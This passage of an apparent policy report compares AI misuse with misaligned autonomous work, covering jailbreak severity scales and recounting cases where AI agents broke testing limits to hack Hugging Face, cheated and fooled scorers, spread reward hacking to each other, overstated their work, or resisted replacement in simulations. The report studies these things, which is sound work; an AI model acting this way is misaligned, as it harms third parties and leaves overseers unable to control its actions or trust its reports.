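| Capability gain | Output at expert level, or work that greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, with little skill at using AI models | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
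| Discoverability | It is public, or easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret |

The sum of the four scores gives a level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers might raise the result if the developer has no quick fix, or if one output is dangerous enough by itself, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is.

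Anthropic applies the scale to Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw that every scanner now detects. If a jailbroken model had found it before anyone else, the capability gain would have been high. If the technique found nothing else, it would score zero for breadth, and the total might understate the danger. Reviewers could correct for this, because the scale lists a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level. The same output today provides no capability gain, so the jailbreak is CJS-0. A test of jailbreak resistance would record the same failure in both cases.

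The calculation behind the first axis is a subtraction. If J is what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model, and S is what the attacker can do with the best substitute, then

uplift = J − S

Between 2021 and today J stayed the same and S rose to meet it.

S also differs between attackers, so a single public score can't represent it. Suppose, for illustration, that a jailbroken model would find ten serious flaws in a ministry's software, GPT-5.5 would find nine without a jailbreak, and an open-weight model would find six. A criminal who doesn't mind using a monitored service gains one flaw from the jailbreak. The state hacking group gains four if it will do this work only on its own machines or through a jailbreak it trusts. If an open-weight model that finds nine is later released, the group's gain also falls to one, even though the jailbreak and the safeguards haven't changed.

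Applying the scale to the Amazon finding shows that much of the dispute depended on one number, the capability gain. The gain was zero according to Anthropic's evidence, which made the finding CJS-0. By the officials' account, both the gain and the breadth were very high. Because the technique was also fairly simple and the press had described it within days, that account would have put the finding near the top of the scale.

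Critics' main objection to the scale is that developers still grade jailbreaks of their own models. Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI welcomed the scale in AI Frontiers in August, but argued that developers have reason to grade leniently because a serious jailbreak harms their reputation. They proposed an independent clearinghouse that would take reports from anyone, score them by one public standard, notify all the affected companies at once and publish statistics after a limited period of secrecy. Software security has had such a body since 1988. If AI had had one in June, neither Anthropic nor the White House would have had to judge Amazon's report.

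CNAS had proposed a rival scale on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Three of its axes resemble Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on (breadth), how much danger it adds beyond what is already available, and how many people can obtain the technique. The fourth, depth, which Anthropic's scale lacks, is whether a jailbreak works for only one exchange or keeps working through a long agent task. For a group that wants a month of work from a model, depth may matter more than breadth. CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it against other companies' models and match the response to the severity, from a patch through identity checks to a shutdown. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, a patch would have been enough.

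Both scales fit amateurs and criminals better than states, because both lower the score of a technique that few people can find or use. Anthropic adds up the scores on four axes, so a secret jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three ties with one that scores 1 on each. That is reasonable if the concern is how fast a technique will spread. But a state service with 100 specialists can work on a jailbreak for months and doesn't want it to spread, so capability gain is nearly all that matters in its case.

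### When jailbreak resistance is the right measure

Eric Rescorla, a computer security specialist, argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that jailbreak resistance cannot protect against sophisticated actors. Rescorla grants that safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, though attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. But sophisticated users can avoid these safeguards by running open models, which have no enforceable limits and are already good enough for many purposes. Rescorla concludes that policy should focus on the effects of misuse, for example by making software harder to break into, rather than rely on preventing misuse.

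Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had reached a similar conclusion in 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, with an argument that would hold even if no open model existed. Whether a piece of work is harmful depends on its context, and an attacker can withhold that context from the model. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email that urges someone to open a link. The malicious part is on the linked page, which the model never sees, so to refuse all phishing emails, a model would have to refuse ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences, such as email scanners, placed where attackers use a model's output. They also recommend judging each model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from existing models and other tools.

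They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also think monitoring is a real advantage of closed models.

The Amazon case fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument closely. A request for a model to repair a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or from someone who plans to attack everyone who hasn't installed the repair. Anthropic's fix had the drawback they predicted, because the new classifier caught more innocent programmers along with the technique. Their 2024 judgement that open models posed a low marginal risk for automated vulnerability detection has held up less well, since an open model has now built complete browser exploits by itself. They concede that defences outside the model also burden everyone else, because the whole of society has to adapt to what attackers can now produce.

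Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. This is clearly correct, but it leaves open which protections belong where.

Timm and colleagues make the most practical case for jailbreak resistance. Their minimum standard requires developers to use defences that others in the industry have already described publicly and deployed, so that no readily available jailbreak reliably produces usable help with weapons of mass destruction, explosives or cyberattacks. They don't try to define how much resistance is enough, which they consider a complex question because attackers look for the weakest point. A developer that fails to meet the minimum has left a weakness that known engineering would fix, and two of the four leading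 models in FAR.AI's July tests fell well short.

Timm and colleagues say that passing the minimum standard does not make a model secure. None of the variants in their July search was a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, but by 3 August Barton-Cooper and Gleave could point to one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. The standard is therefore useful for judging how well a model resists people who copy methods from public forums, but it is little help in judging how well the model would resist a state service, which would develop its own.

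Rescorla's argument is strongest for work that a substitute can do, such as sorting a ministry's stolen email, but it fails for work that only a model like Mythos can do. If the state hacking group needs such a model to find a chain of unknown flaws, it has to jailbreak the public version, steal a partner's login, steal the weights or wait. The difficulty of the jailbreak then matters even to a state, provided that the other three options are at least as burdensome.

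Narayanan and Kapoor's point about what a safeguard can recognise limits this further. A classifier can block requests for ransomware with little effect on honest users. But it can't distinguish a program's maintainer from a spy when either asks for help finding deep flaws, so Fable 5's safeguards are meant to block that help for both. Jailbreak resistance can enforce this restriction, but exempting only the maintainer requires vetted access.

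The protection is also temporary. Moussouris predicted in June that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos within months. An ability that justified strict safeguards at Fable 5's launch may need only ordinary ones by the next year, when a wide safety margin would mainly slow down defenders. Whenever a strong open model appears, a developer would have to repeat the comparison with substitutes and decide which of its blocks still withhold anything an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

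## Arguments comparing misuse with misaligned autonomous work

The safeguards on Fable 5 are meant to stop misuse and do much less about misaligned autonomous work, in which an AI agent pursues ends that nobody intended. A developer has limited money and staff to divide between the two problems, so it needs to estimate which does more damage.

### Counting harmful events

One way to compare misuse with misaligned autonomous work is to count the seriously harmful events each causes in a year. The two formulas below are illustrations written for this report, and the numbers that follow are invented.

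misuse = capable attackers × attempts each × success rate

misaligned work = tasks given to agents × rate of seriously harmful deviation × share not caught

If 100 capable attackers make 20 attempts each and 10% of the attempts succeed, they cause 200 harmful events. If people give agents 10 million tasks, agents deviate in a seriously harmful way in one task out of 100,000, and checks miss half of these deviations, the agents cause 50. Under these assumptions, misuse causes four times as many harmful events as misaligned autonomous work.

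If the deviation rate is one in 10,000 instead, misaligned work causes 500 events, more than misuse does. It would be easy to misjudge the rate by that much. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would have to watch about 300,000 tasks without a serious deviation, according to the statistical rule that FAR.AI applied to its failed jailbreak searches.

The misuse formula resembles one that security researchers already use. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. For one kind, the researchers asked nine security experts how AI would change each factor. The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities.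 Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

The damage term matters because counting events alone gives a stolen mailing list the same weight as a blackout. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) likewise multiplies the number of successful attacks by the harm each one does. If the average misuse event in the example causes $1 million in damage and the average misaligned one causes $10 million, misuse does $200 million of damage and misaligned work does $500 million, even though misuse is four times as common.

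A fair comparison would also count only the misuse that the model adds. If attackers cause 200 misuse events with the model and would have managed 120 with their other tools, the model adds 80. The comparison would likewise count only the harm that agents add, since the employees they replace sometimes steal and sabotage too.

An average also doesn't show whether copies of one model fail together. If the 10 million tasks go wrong independently, the yearly total will usually be between about 40 and 60. Suppose instead that each year there is a 1% chance of a flawed model update that causes 5,000 uncaught events, and otherwise there are none. The average is still 50, but the model would look safe in 99 years out of 100. Attackers who share a jailbreak can also succeed together, but they differ in skill, targets and nerve, whereas copies of a model have identical weights. If the monitor is another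 copy, it may miss the deviations it is meant to catch.

### Why misaligned work could be the larger risk

Misaligned work does not require an attacker, so the agents in the example would still cause 50 harmful events if all misuse stopped. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) studies what agents trained to be helpful do when something in their environment fails. It describes a shift from reliable work to unguided exploration, which can include harmful actions. According to the paper, it is unclear whether defences against attackers would prevent this, because there is no attacker to stop.

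Some of that harm is closer to an accident. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind strategy paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call harm misalignment if the AI system knows that the developer did not intend it, and a mistake if the system doesn't know that its actions will cause harm. They expect mistakes to be much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, works well against them. If more of the 50 events are mistakes, they give less support to the fear of an AI that works against its owners.

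Misaligned work should also grow as companies deploy more agents. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons why better models are riskier, and each raises at least one term in the formula. Models that can reason in ways people can't read are more likely to become seriously misaligned without anyone noticing, which raises the deviation rate. People give capable models more work, wider permissions and less supervision, which raises the number of tasks and the share of deviations not caught. Capable models are also better at getting around controls, which raises that share further. Doubling all three terms raises the number of events in the example from 50 to 400.

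Better models also help attackers, but the number of people who want to do serious harm is limited, while the number of tasks AI does autonomously can grow as fast as companies can buy computing power. This is a good argument about the long run, but it is weaker in the short run because AI can also turn unskilled people who already mean harm into capable attackers.

An agent may also start with access that an attacker has to work for. The state hacking group spends a month getting into a foreign ministry's email. If the ministry uses an agent to sort that email, the agent has the passwords from its first day, and its traffic looks normal because reading the email is its job. Shah and colleagues therefore borrow an approach from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider. They limit what it can reach and monitor what it does, in case training has failed to align it.

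Another argument is that society is better prepared for misuse than for misalignment. *Alignment is not all you need*, a forum post, describes the view that existing methods, such as those that stop bioterrorists, can deal with most misuse, whereas researchers have worked on misalignment for years without solving it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* adds that policymakers are starting to address misuse but are less aware of misalignment. The argument applies to amateurs and most criminals, whom the police can arrest, but applies poorly to state services, which their own governments protect.

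### Why misuse could be the larger risk

Hostile people clearly exist. Developers have caught spies and criminals using their models, and military coups have been common when people could get away with them, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with the researcher Tom Davidson. The claim that advanced AI would try to seize power depends much more on theory. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend that claim in *Misalignment or misuse?*, but they call it credible rather than established and say that establishing it would probably take extensive empirical evidence.

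Misuse may also become a serious problem sooner than misalignment. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an older forum post, argues that people will be able to use AI to do serious harm on purpose well before misalignment could cause such harm, because misalignment mainly becomes a problem once people can no longer fully check an AI's work. Agents with wide permissions weaken this argument, because a company that could check an agent's work may choose not to. Even if misuse comes first, it could still be the smaller problem.

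People who misuse AI can also choose their targets, whereas an agent that deviates by accident does so wherever it happens to be working, which is usually somewhere unimportant. If one task in 1,000 involves a critical system such as a power grid, the 50 misaligned events a year would hit such a system about once every 20 years. The 100 attackers could aim all 2,000 of their attempts at power grids. The attackers' advantage disappears if the agent deviates deliberately, because an agent pursuing its own plan could choose its targets too.

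The most extreme case compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over for itself. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough note for discussion, argues that takeover by a human could plausibly be worse, because future AI systems will probably meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human does.

A forum page with the same title, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, raises the difficulty that people know much less about what an AI's values will be than about a human's, and that whoever seizes power is likely to have worse values than average. Suppose, for illustration, that human values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that AI values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, that higher scores are better, and that only those who score below −1 would seize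 power. The humans who seized power would average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8, even though AIs as a whole have better values on average. The result could reverse if AI values varied less, so the argument depends on how much they vary, which nobody can yet measure.

The last argument for focusing on misuse is that making AI more obedient may also make it easier to misuse. In *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies*, Simon Friederich argued that advanced AI systems that always try to do what their operators want would create catastrophic risks, mainly by concentrating power in the operators' hands. On this view, work that reduces the risk from misaligned AI increases the risk from misuse.

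### The tradeoff between alignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine that claim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as future AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. They consider both risks severe. A misaligned AGI would have goals its designers did not intend. Because power helps with almost any goal, it would have a reason to overpower humanity if it could.

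They answer two objections to this. The first is that extreme power may be no more useful than moderate power, and hard to get. They reply that more power does help with open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, and that a system far superior to people could find it easy to seize. The second is that an AGI might act on a collection of habits rather than pursue a fixed goal. They reply that it would still be able to plan, and that training could reward seeking power as a useful habit. In any case, they argue, creating a misaligned AGI would be like awaiting superintelligent aliens whose intentions are unknown, which is too dangerous even if every theory about the aliens is wrong.

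An aligned AGI removes the danger of misaligned autonomous work but gives enormous power to whoever controls it. Misusing that much power requires alignment, since nobody could carry out a long plan with a system that doesn't reliably follow instructions.

Several current methods could make such misuse easier. Developers use human or AI ratings of a model's answers to train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. A malicious user also wants a helpful and honest model, so if the training for harmlessness fails, the rest of the training helps that user. A second method, representation engineering, directly changes a model's internal activity. It can make a model more honest, for example, but also less honest. It requires access to the model's internals, so for now only developers and people who hold the weights can use it. Researchers also try to make AI corrigible, which means that people can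 correct its goals from outside, but whoever controls the corrections can then give the AI any goal.

In principle, however, the tradeoff can be avoided. An aligned AGI that serves a small group puts everyone else at risk, but one that gave weight to the interests of every being that matters morally would leave nobody out. An AI could also have aligned goals now without being built to adopt whatever its controllers want later. It would be harder to use for a long criminal plan, though it could become misaligned as people's goals changed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that these possibilities offer much protection in practice, because someone who has the weights can use the same methods to retrain a model with good goals.

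They see more promise in robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone gives it unusual or hostile inputs. Jailbreak resistance, one form of this, makes misuse harder without making the model more obedient, although a perfectly robust model with bad goals would be hard to redirect.

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, tested the tradeoff by experiment. They trained versions of a small open model, Mistral-7B, on three sets of written principles. One set described an ordinary helpful and harmless assistant, another a virtuous agent with its own projects and a sense of its own worth, and the third a subordinate agent whose goals humans set. They then asked the models whether they agreed with 779 statements on topics such as gaining power and escaping oversight, and sent them harmful requests from a standard test.

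The subordinate models expressed the least desire for power and independence but gave the most unsafe answers to harmful requests. The virtuous models were the most inclined towards power and independence, but they answered harmful requests as safely as the ordinary assistant did. Virtuous and subordinate versions of a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B, showed the same contrast in simulated jobs where the model learned, for example, that its employer planned to replace it or require approval for its actions.

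The results support the tradeoff, but the measure of dangerous behaviour is broad. In the simulated jobs, a model could count as resisting a decision whether it blackmailed someone or only asked the employer to reconsider. The original model had given unsafe answers to harmful requests 96% of the time. The training tended to make all three kinds of model safer than that, though subordination made the improvement smaller.

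The subordinate models deferred to human authority in general, but a developer could instead train a model to obey the developer and refuse harmful requests from customers. That would keep much of the protection against outsiders such as the state hacking group, but the developer's own leadership could still misuse the model.

The yearly counts show when a gain in obedience is worth having. Suppose new training halves the deviation rate, which prevents 25 misaligned events. If it also raises the attackers' success rate from 10% to 12.5%, it adds 50 misuse events and does more harm than good. The break-even success rate is 11.25%. Above that, the developer would need better jailbreak resistance or monitoring for the training to reduce harm overall, unless the misaligned events are more damaging than the misuse events.

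Other measures can conflict in the same way. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, give the example of training a model to make fewer factual errors. This reduces misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which worries people who fear an AI takeover. Jha and colleagues accept that some measures, such as filtering a model's training data, serve several aims at once.

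Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think public policy avoids the tradeoff more often than technical work does. In their view, independent risk assessments, identity checks on customers, clear liability for harm and a slower race between developers should all reduce one risk without raising the other. However, *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns* points out that a laboratory that trusts itself and mainly fears misuse has a reason to race, so that it can build a defensive system before someone worse builds a dangerous one. People who mainly fear accidents consider this one of the worst things a laboratory could do.

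### Whether to keep the distinction

Richard Ngo proposed in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that people stop dividing AI risks into misuse and misalignment. He argued that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to carry out a task on its own. It will then behave much like an agent that started the same work unprompted, so Ngo doubted that the instruction is the best basis for separating the two kinds of risk.

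Some technical work also applies to both misuse and misalignment. Monitoring users and monitoring agents require much of the same infrastructure. Checking a model for a hidden trigger that someone has planted resembles checking whether it will abandon its good behaviour when circumstances change, since in both cases some input causes the model's behaviour to change suddenly.

Ngo also argued that who is involved matters more than which category the harm belongs to. Someone who fears that terrorists will build biological weapons may want to restrict open-weight models, while someone who fears military programmes may want more of them, because states will have capable AI anyway and open models help defenders. A misaligned model on one remote server is likewise a very different problem from one deployed throughout a major army. Ngo therefore suggested thinking about "misaligned coalitions",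 groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, regardless of who is in charge.

*Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, another forum post, objects to a similar division for a different reason. It argues that "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world and "accident" suggests bad luck, when the more likely culprits are fairly ordinary people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. A company that releases a barely tested agent fits that description better than it fits either label.

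The reply to Ngo is that misuse and misalignment call for different defences. Shah and colleagues distinguish them by who has the bad intent, because measures against a hostile person differ greatly from measures against a hostile AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes them, because misuse can occur while a system does exactly what its user asks.

Whether the state hacking group sends an agent to copy the ministry's email archive or the ministry's own agent starts copying it unprompted, the logs show an agent moving a large amount of email, and a monitor that stops such transfers works in both cases. Other defences help in only one. Closing accounts and checking customers' identities would hinder the hackers but not the ministry's agent, whose user is honest. Retraining the agent's model might fix the ministry's problem, but it would not affect a group running an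 open-weight model on its own machines. Ngo's proposal therefore suits monitoring and response planning, but a developer choosing what to build still needs to know whether the harm began with a person or with the model.

Some cases involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company. They expect such cases to usually require defences against both problems. The company would have to shut the criminal out and also find out why its model tried to copy its weights.

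## Incidents, tests and expert assessments of both risks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. The case can be compared with recorded break-ins by spies and criminals because both companies published accounts of it and outside investigators read the agents' transcripts.

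### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI reduced their refusals of hacking requests and left off the classifiers that screen its public service, as it explained when it disclosed the incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

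OpenAI had given the agents no internet access and meant them to work separately, but they got around both limits. METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

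The attack grew out of a misunderstanding, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most agents had already found their hidden answers by cheating. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and told the others that the scorer would also check how they got the answers. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents gained nothing from days of hacking.

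The harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI adds that agents copied some private test data into a public dataset, used four accounts on four other services, and took full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed. The agent also ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

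Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and OpenAI paused some of its training. This harm was modest compared with that done by GTG-20006, the Russian-linked group that stole email from at least eight organisations. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

### Misuse, misalignment or a failed test

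The break-in at Hugging Face looked like misuse to the company. When it announced the incident on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible and guessed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July. An intruder's traces may not show whether a person ordered the intrusion, so some future cases will probably be misclassified.

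No person directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack wasn't misuse. OpenAI had directed them to hack only the software in the test. Shah and colleagues call harm misalignment when the AI system knows that its developer did not intend the harm, and some of the agents' written reasoning meets that standard. One agent noted that using a leaked Hugging Face credential was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused to consider whether to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others called the attack unethical and left.

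These agents were trying to get a test result and showed little sign of a larger plan. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they put great effort into deceiving the scorer. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised a command as something else. The examples the investigators saw were trials that a reader would easily notice.

The test was also badly run. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents were stuck on problems that may have been impossible to solve without cheating, and they rarely gave up. OpenAI already had a system that reads a model's reasoning and raises an alarm, but it wasn't running on this test. The company calculates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached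 Hugging Face. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed message board activity and unauthorized internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what it meant.

The agents tried to compromise infrastructure because they were misaligned, and poor testing allowed them to succeed. OpenAI later found that adding the public ChatGPT's instructions and software could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. A hundredfold cut would have reduced the 700 attackers to roughly seven. But seven might still have succeeded, because a single agent found the credentials that the others then used.

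A state that stole a model's weights and trained away its refusals would have something close to what OpenAI was testing in this episode, with nobody monitoring it. The state would also need a great deal of computing power, since the agents behind most of the attack used very large amounts of reasoning. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

Safeguards against misuse hindered Hugging Face's response to the attack. It first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The company advises defenders to have such a model ready before they need one, but does not treat the refusals as an argument against safeguards.

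### Cheating that spreads among agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to measure how readily agents lead each other into reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used six leading commercial models and some open ones. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

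In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, which normally carried the label "accepted" or "rejected".

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with an empty record | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with a teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
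| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| On a new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the last one | 70% |
| On a new problem, after seeing an empty record on the last one | 32% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

The 33% came largely from one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it.

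Vaid offers two explanations for the jump to 94%. The label may work as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. The record also gives agents a method, because it contains code that passes when every honest solution fails. Both seem to matter. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96%, but only to 68%.

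Warnings worked better if they came before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that wasn't marked as accepted, compared with 82% after seeing one that was. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after a second warning.

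The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The ranking may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another team that found an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

These results undermine any estimate of risk that multiplies the number of tasks by a fixed rate of deviation. The 7% and the 94% both come from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A developer that tested single copies of that model would expect about 70 of 1,000 agents to cheat, but about 940 might cheat if they could all see one accepted cheat. Deviations that spread this way also happen together, as they did in July.

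The cheating was mild, though. The agents gamed a faulty test, which broke a rule but did not involve hacking into anything, so these percentages do not measure the rate of seriously harmful deviation. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In the network experiments, the cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

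### Misalignment in ordinary work

Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the July investigation, had made a broader case in April, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. In his experience, current models often oversell their work, play down problems, stop early while claiming to have finished, and make sloppy work look good. He reports that this happens mostly on larger and harder tasks. Many people, especially at AI companies, believe instead that current models really try to do what they are supposed to do.

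The evidence comes from one researcher's experience, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. But it matches the experience of the spies behind GTG-1002, who had to check Claude's findings because it overstated them. This kind of misalignment therefore makes misuse take more work too.

In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" disputed none of the particular claims but thought the essay had a "missing mood". Greenblatt agreed with much of the comment. The best defence of the employee's view, also raised in that discussion, is that current AIs do not "training-game", meaning they do not work out how they are judged in training and do whatever earns high reward. Sloppy work is a nuisance that a careful user can catch, but a model that training-games is more dangerous because it may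 behave well whenever someone is checking.

The July incident weakens that defence. Agents studied the scorer and spent days planning how to fool it, which OpenAI calls metagaming. But this happened mostly with one unusually persistent research model that no customer has used. Greenblatt's essay argues persuasively that models often fall short of what their developers intend, but the employee could still be right that few models do so deliberately.

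### How developers rate the two risks

Several developers now publish assessments of how dangerous their models are. Anthropic's are among the most detailed and cover both misuse and misalignment, though not every form of either.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. In assessing the risk of sabotage by the model, Anthropic relied partly on expectations, reasoning that earlier models had behaved acceptably and that training gives a model little reason to develop a consistent hidden aim. It also relied on pre-release tests, in which it found no dangerous, coherent goals. It rated the risk from misalignment "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

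The rating for chemical and biological weapons depends much more on whether classifiers stop people from getting help. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers had not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, a gap the company disclosed in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that this led the company to raise its rating for weapons of known kinds as well, though again no higher than "low".

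Each company's safeguard had a gap. OpenAI monitored much of its internal work but not the hacking test, and Anthropic screened its customers but not its contractors. A red team attacking the public product would have found neither gap, but an insider who learned of one could have exploited it with almost no effort or expense.

Anthropic calls both risks "low", but that does not mean they are equal. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the August report, explains that Anthropic modeled the misalignment risk formally and treated the others less formally. The third threat in the report is that AI could automate research and development. Hacking by customers, which makes up much of the company's records of misuse, is not among the three, so the report doesn't show whether Claude does more harm through hackers or through its own misalignment.

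METR has reviewed some of these assessments with access to unpublished material. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and then a revised version that the company sent. METR objected more strongly to the February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR could reach that judgement about the argument and still think the risk is small.

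A company that publishes more also opens itself to more criticism. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose. A rival that published nothing about its contractors might have the same gap or a worse one.

### Misalignment that arises after release

Most of this evidence describes a model before people start using it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model can begin with largely good aims and acquire dangerous ones during use. If an unusually ambitious task led one copy in a million to adopt an ambitious goal, testing before release would almost certainly miss it. But a long-term goal would give that copy a reason to recruit others, which it could do through shared code, stored notes or other copies' instructions.

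A hidden goal that arises in training has to survive most of the developer's tests, but one that arises later does not. Redwood Research therefore considers goals that arise later the most plausible way for current AIs to become consistently hostile. It still thinks that outcome is quite unlikely for now, because the models are unreliable and poor at long, secret plans. In the much milder real case it cites, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X for a time, and the habit spread through public posts.

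By this standard most developers' assessments fall short. Redwood Research compared five:

| Developer and model | What Redwood Research found |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 | No substantive analysis of losing control of the model |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No substantive analysis of losing control of the model |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | More evidence, for example on monitoring, but nothing on spread after release |
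| Meta, Muse Spark | An overall assessment of losing control, but nothing on spread after release |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | A largely good discussion of spread, which the overall rating does not refer to |

According to Redwood Research, one of the main reassurances in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos is that the model isn't good enough at long, stealthy plans to spread misalignment without someone soon noticing. Redwood Research largely agrees but expects better models to remove that protection soon. It argues that a developer's clean record with earlier models is weak evidence that a slightly better one probably won't spread misalignment, because the improvement is what would make spreading possible.

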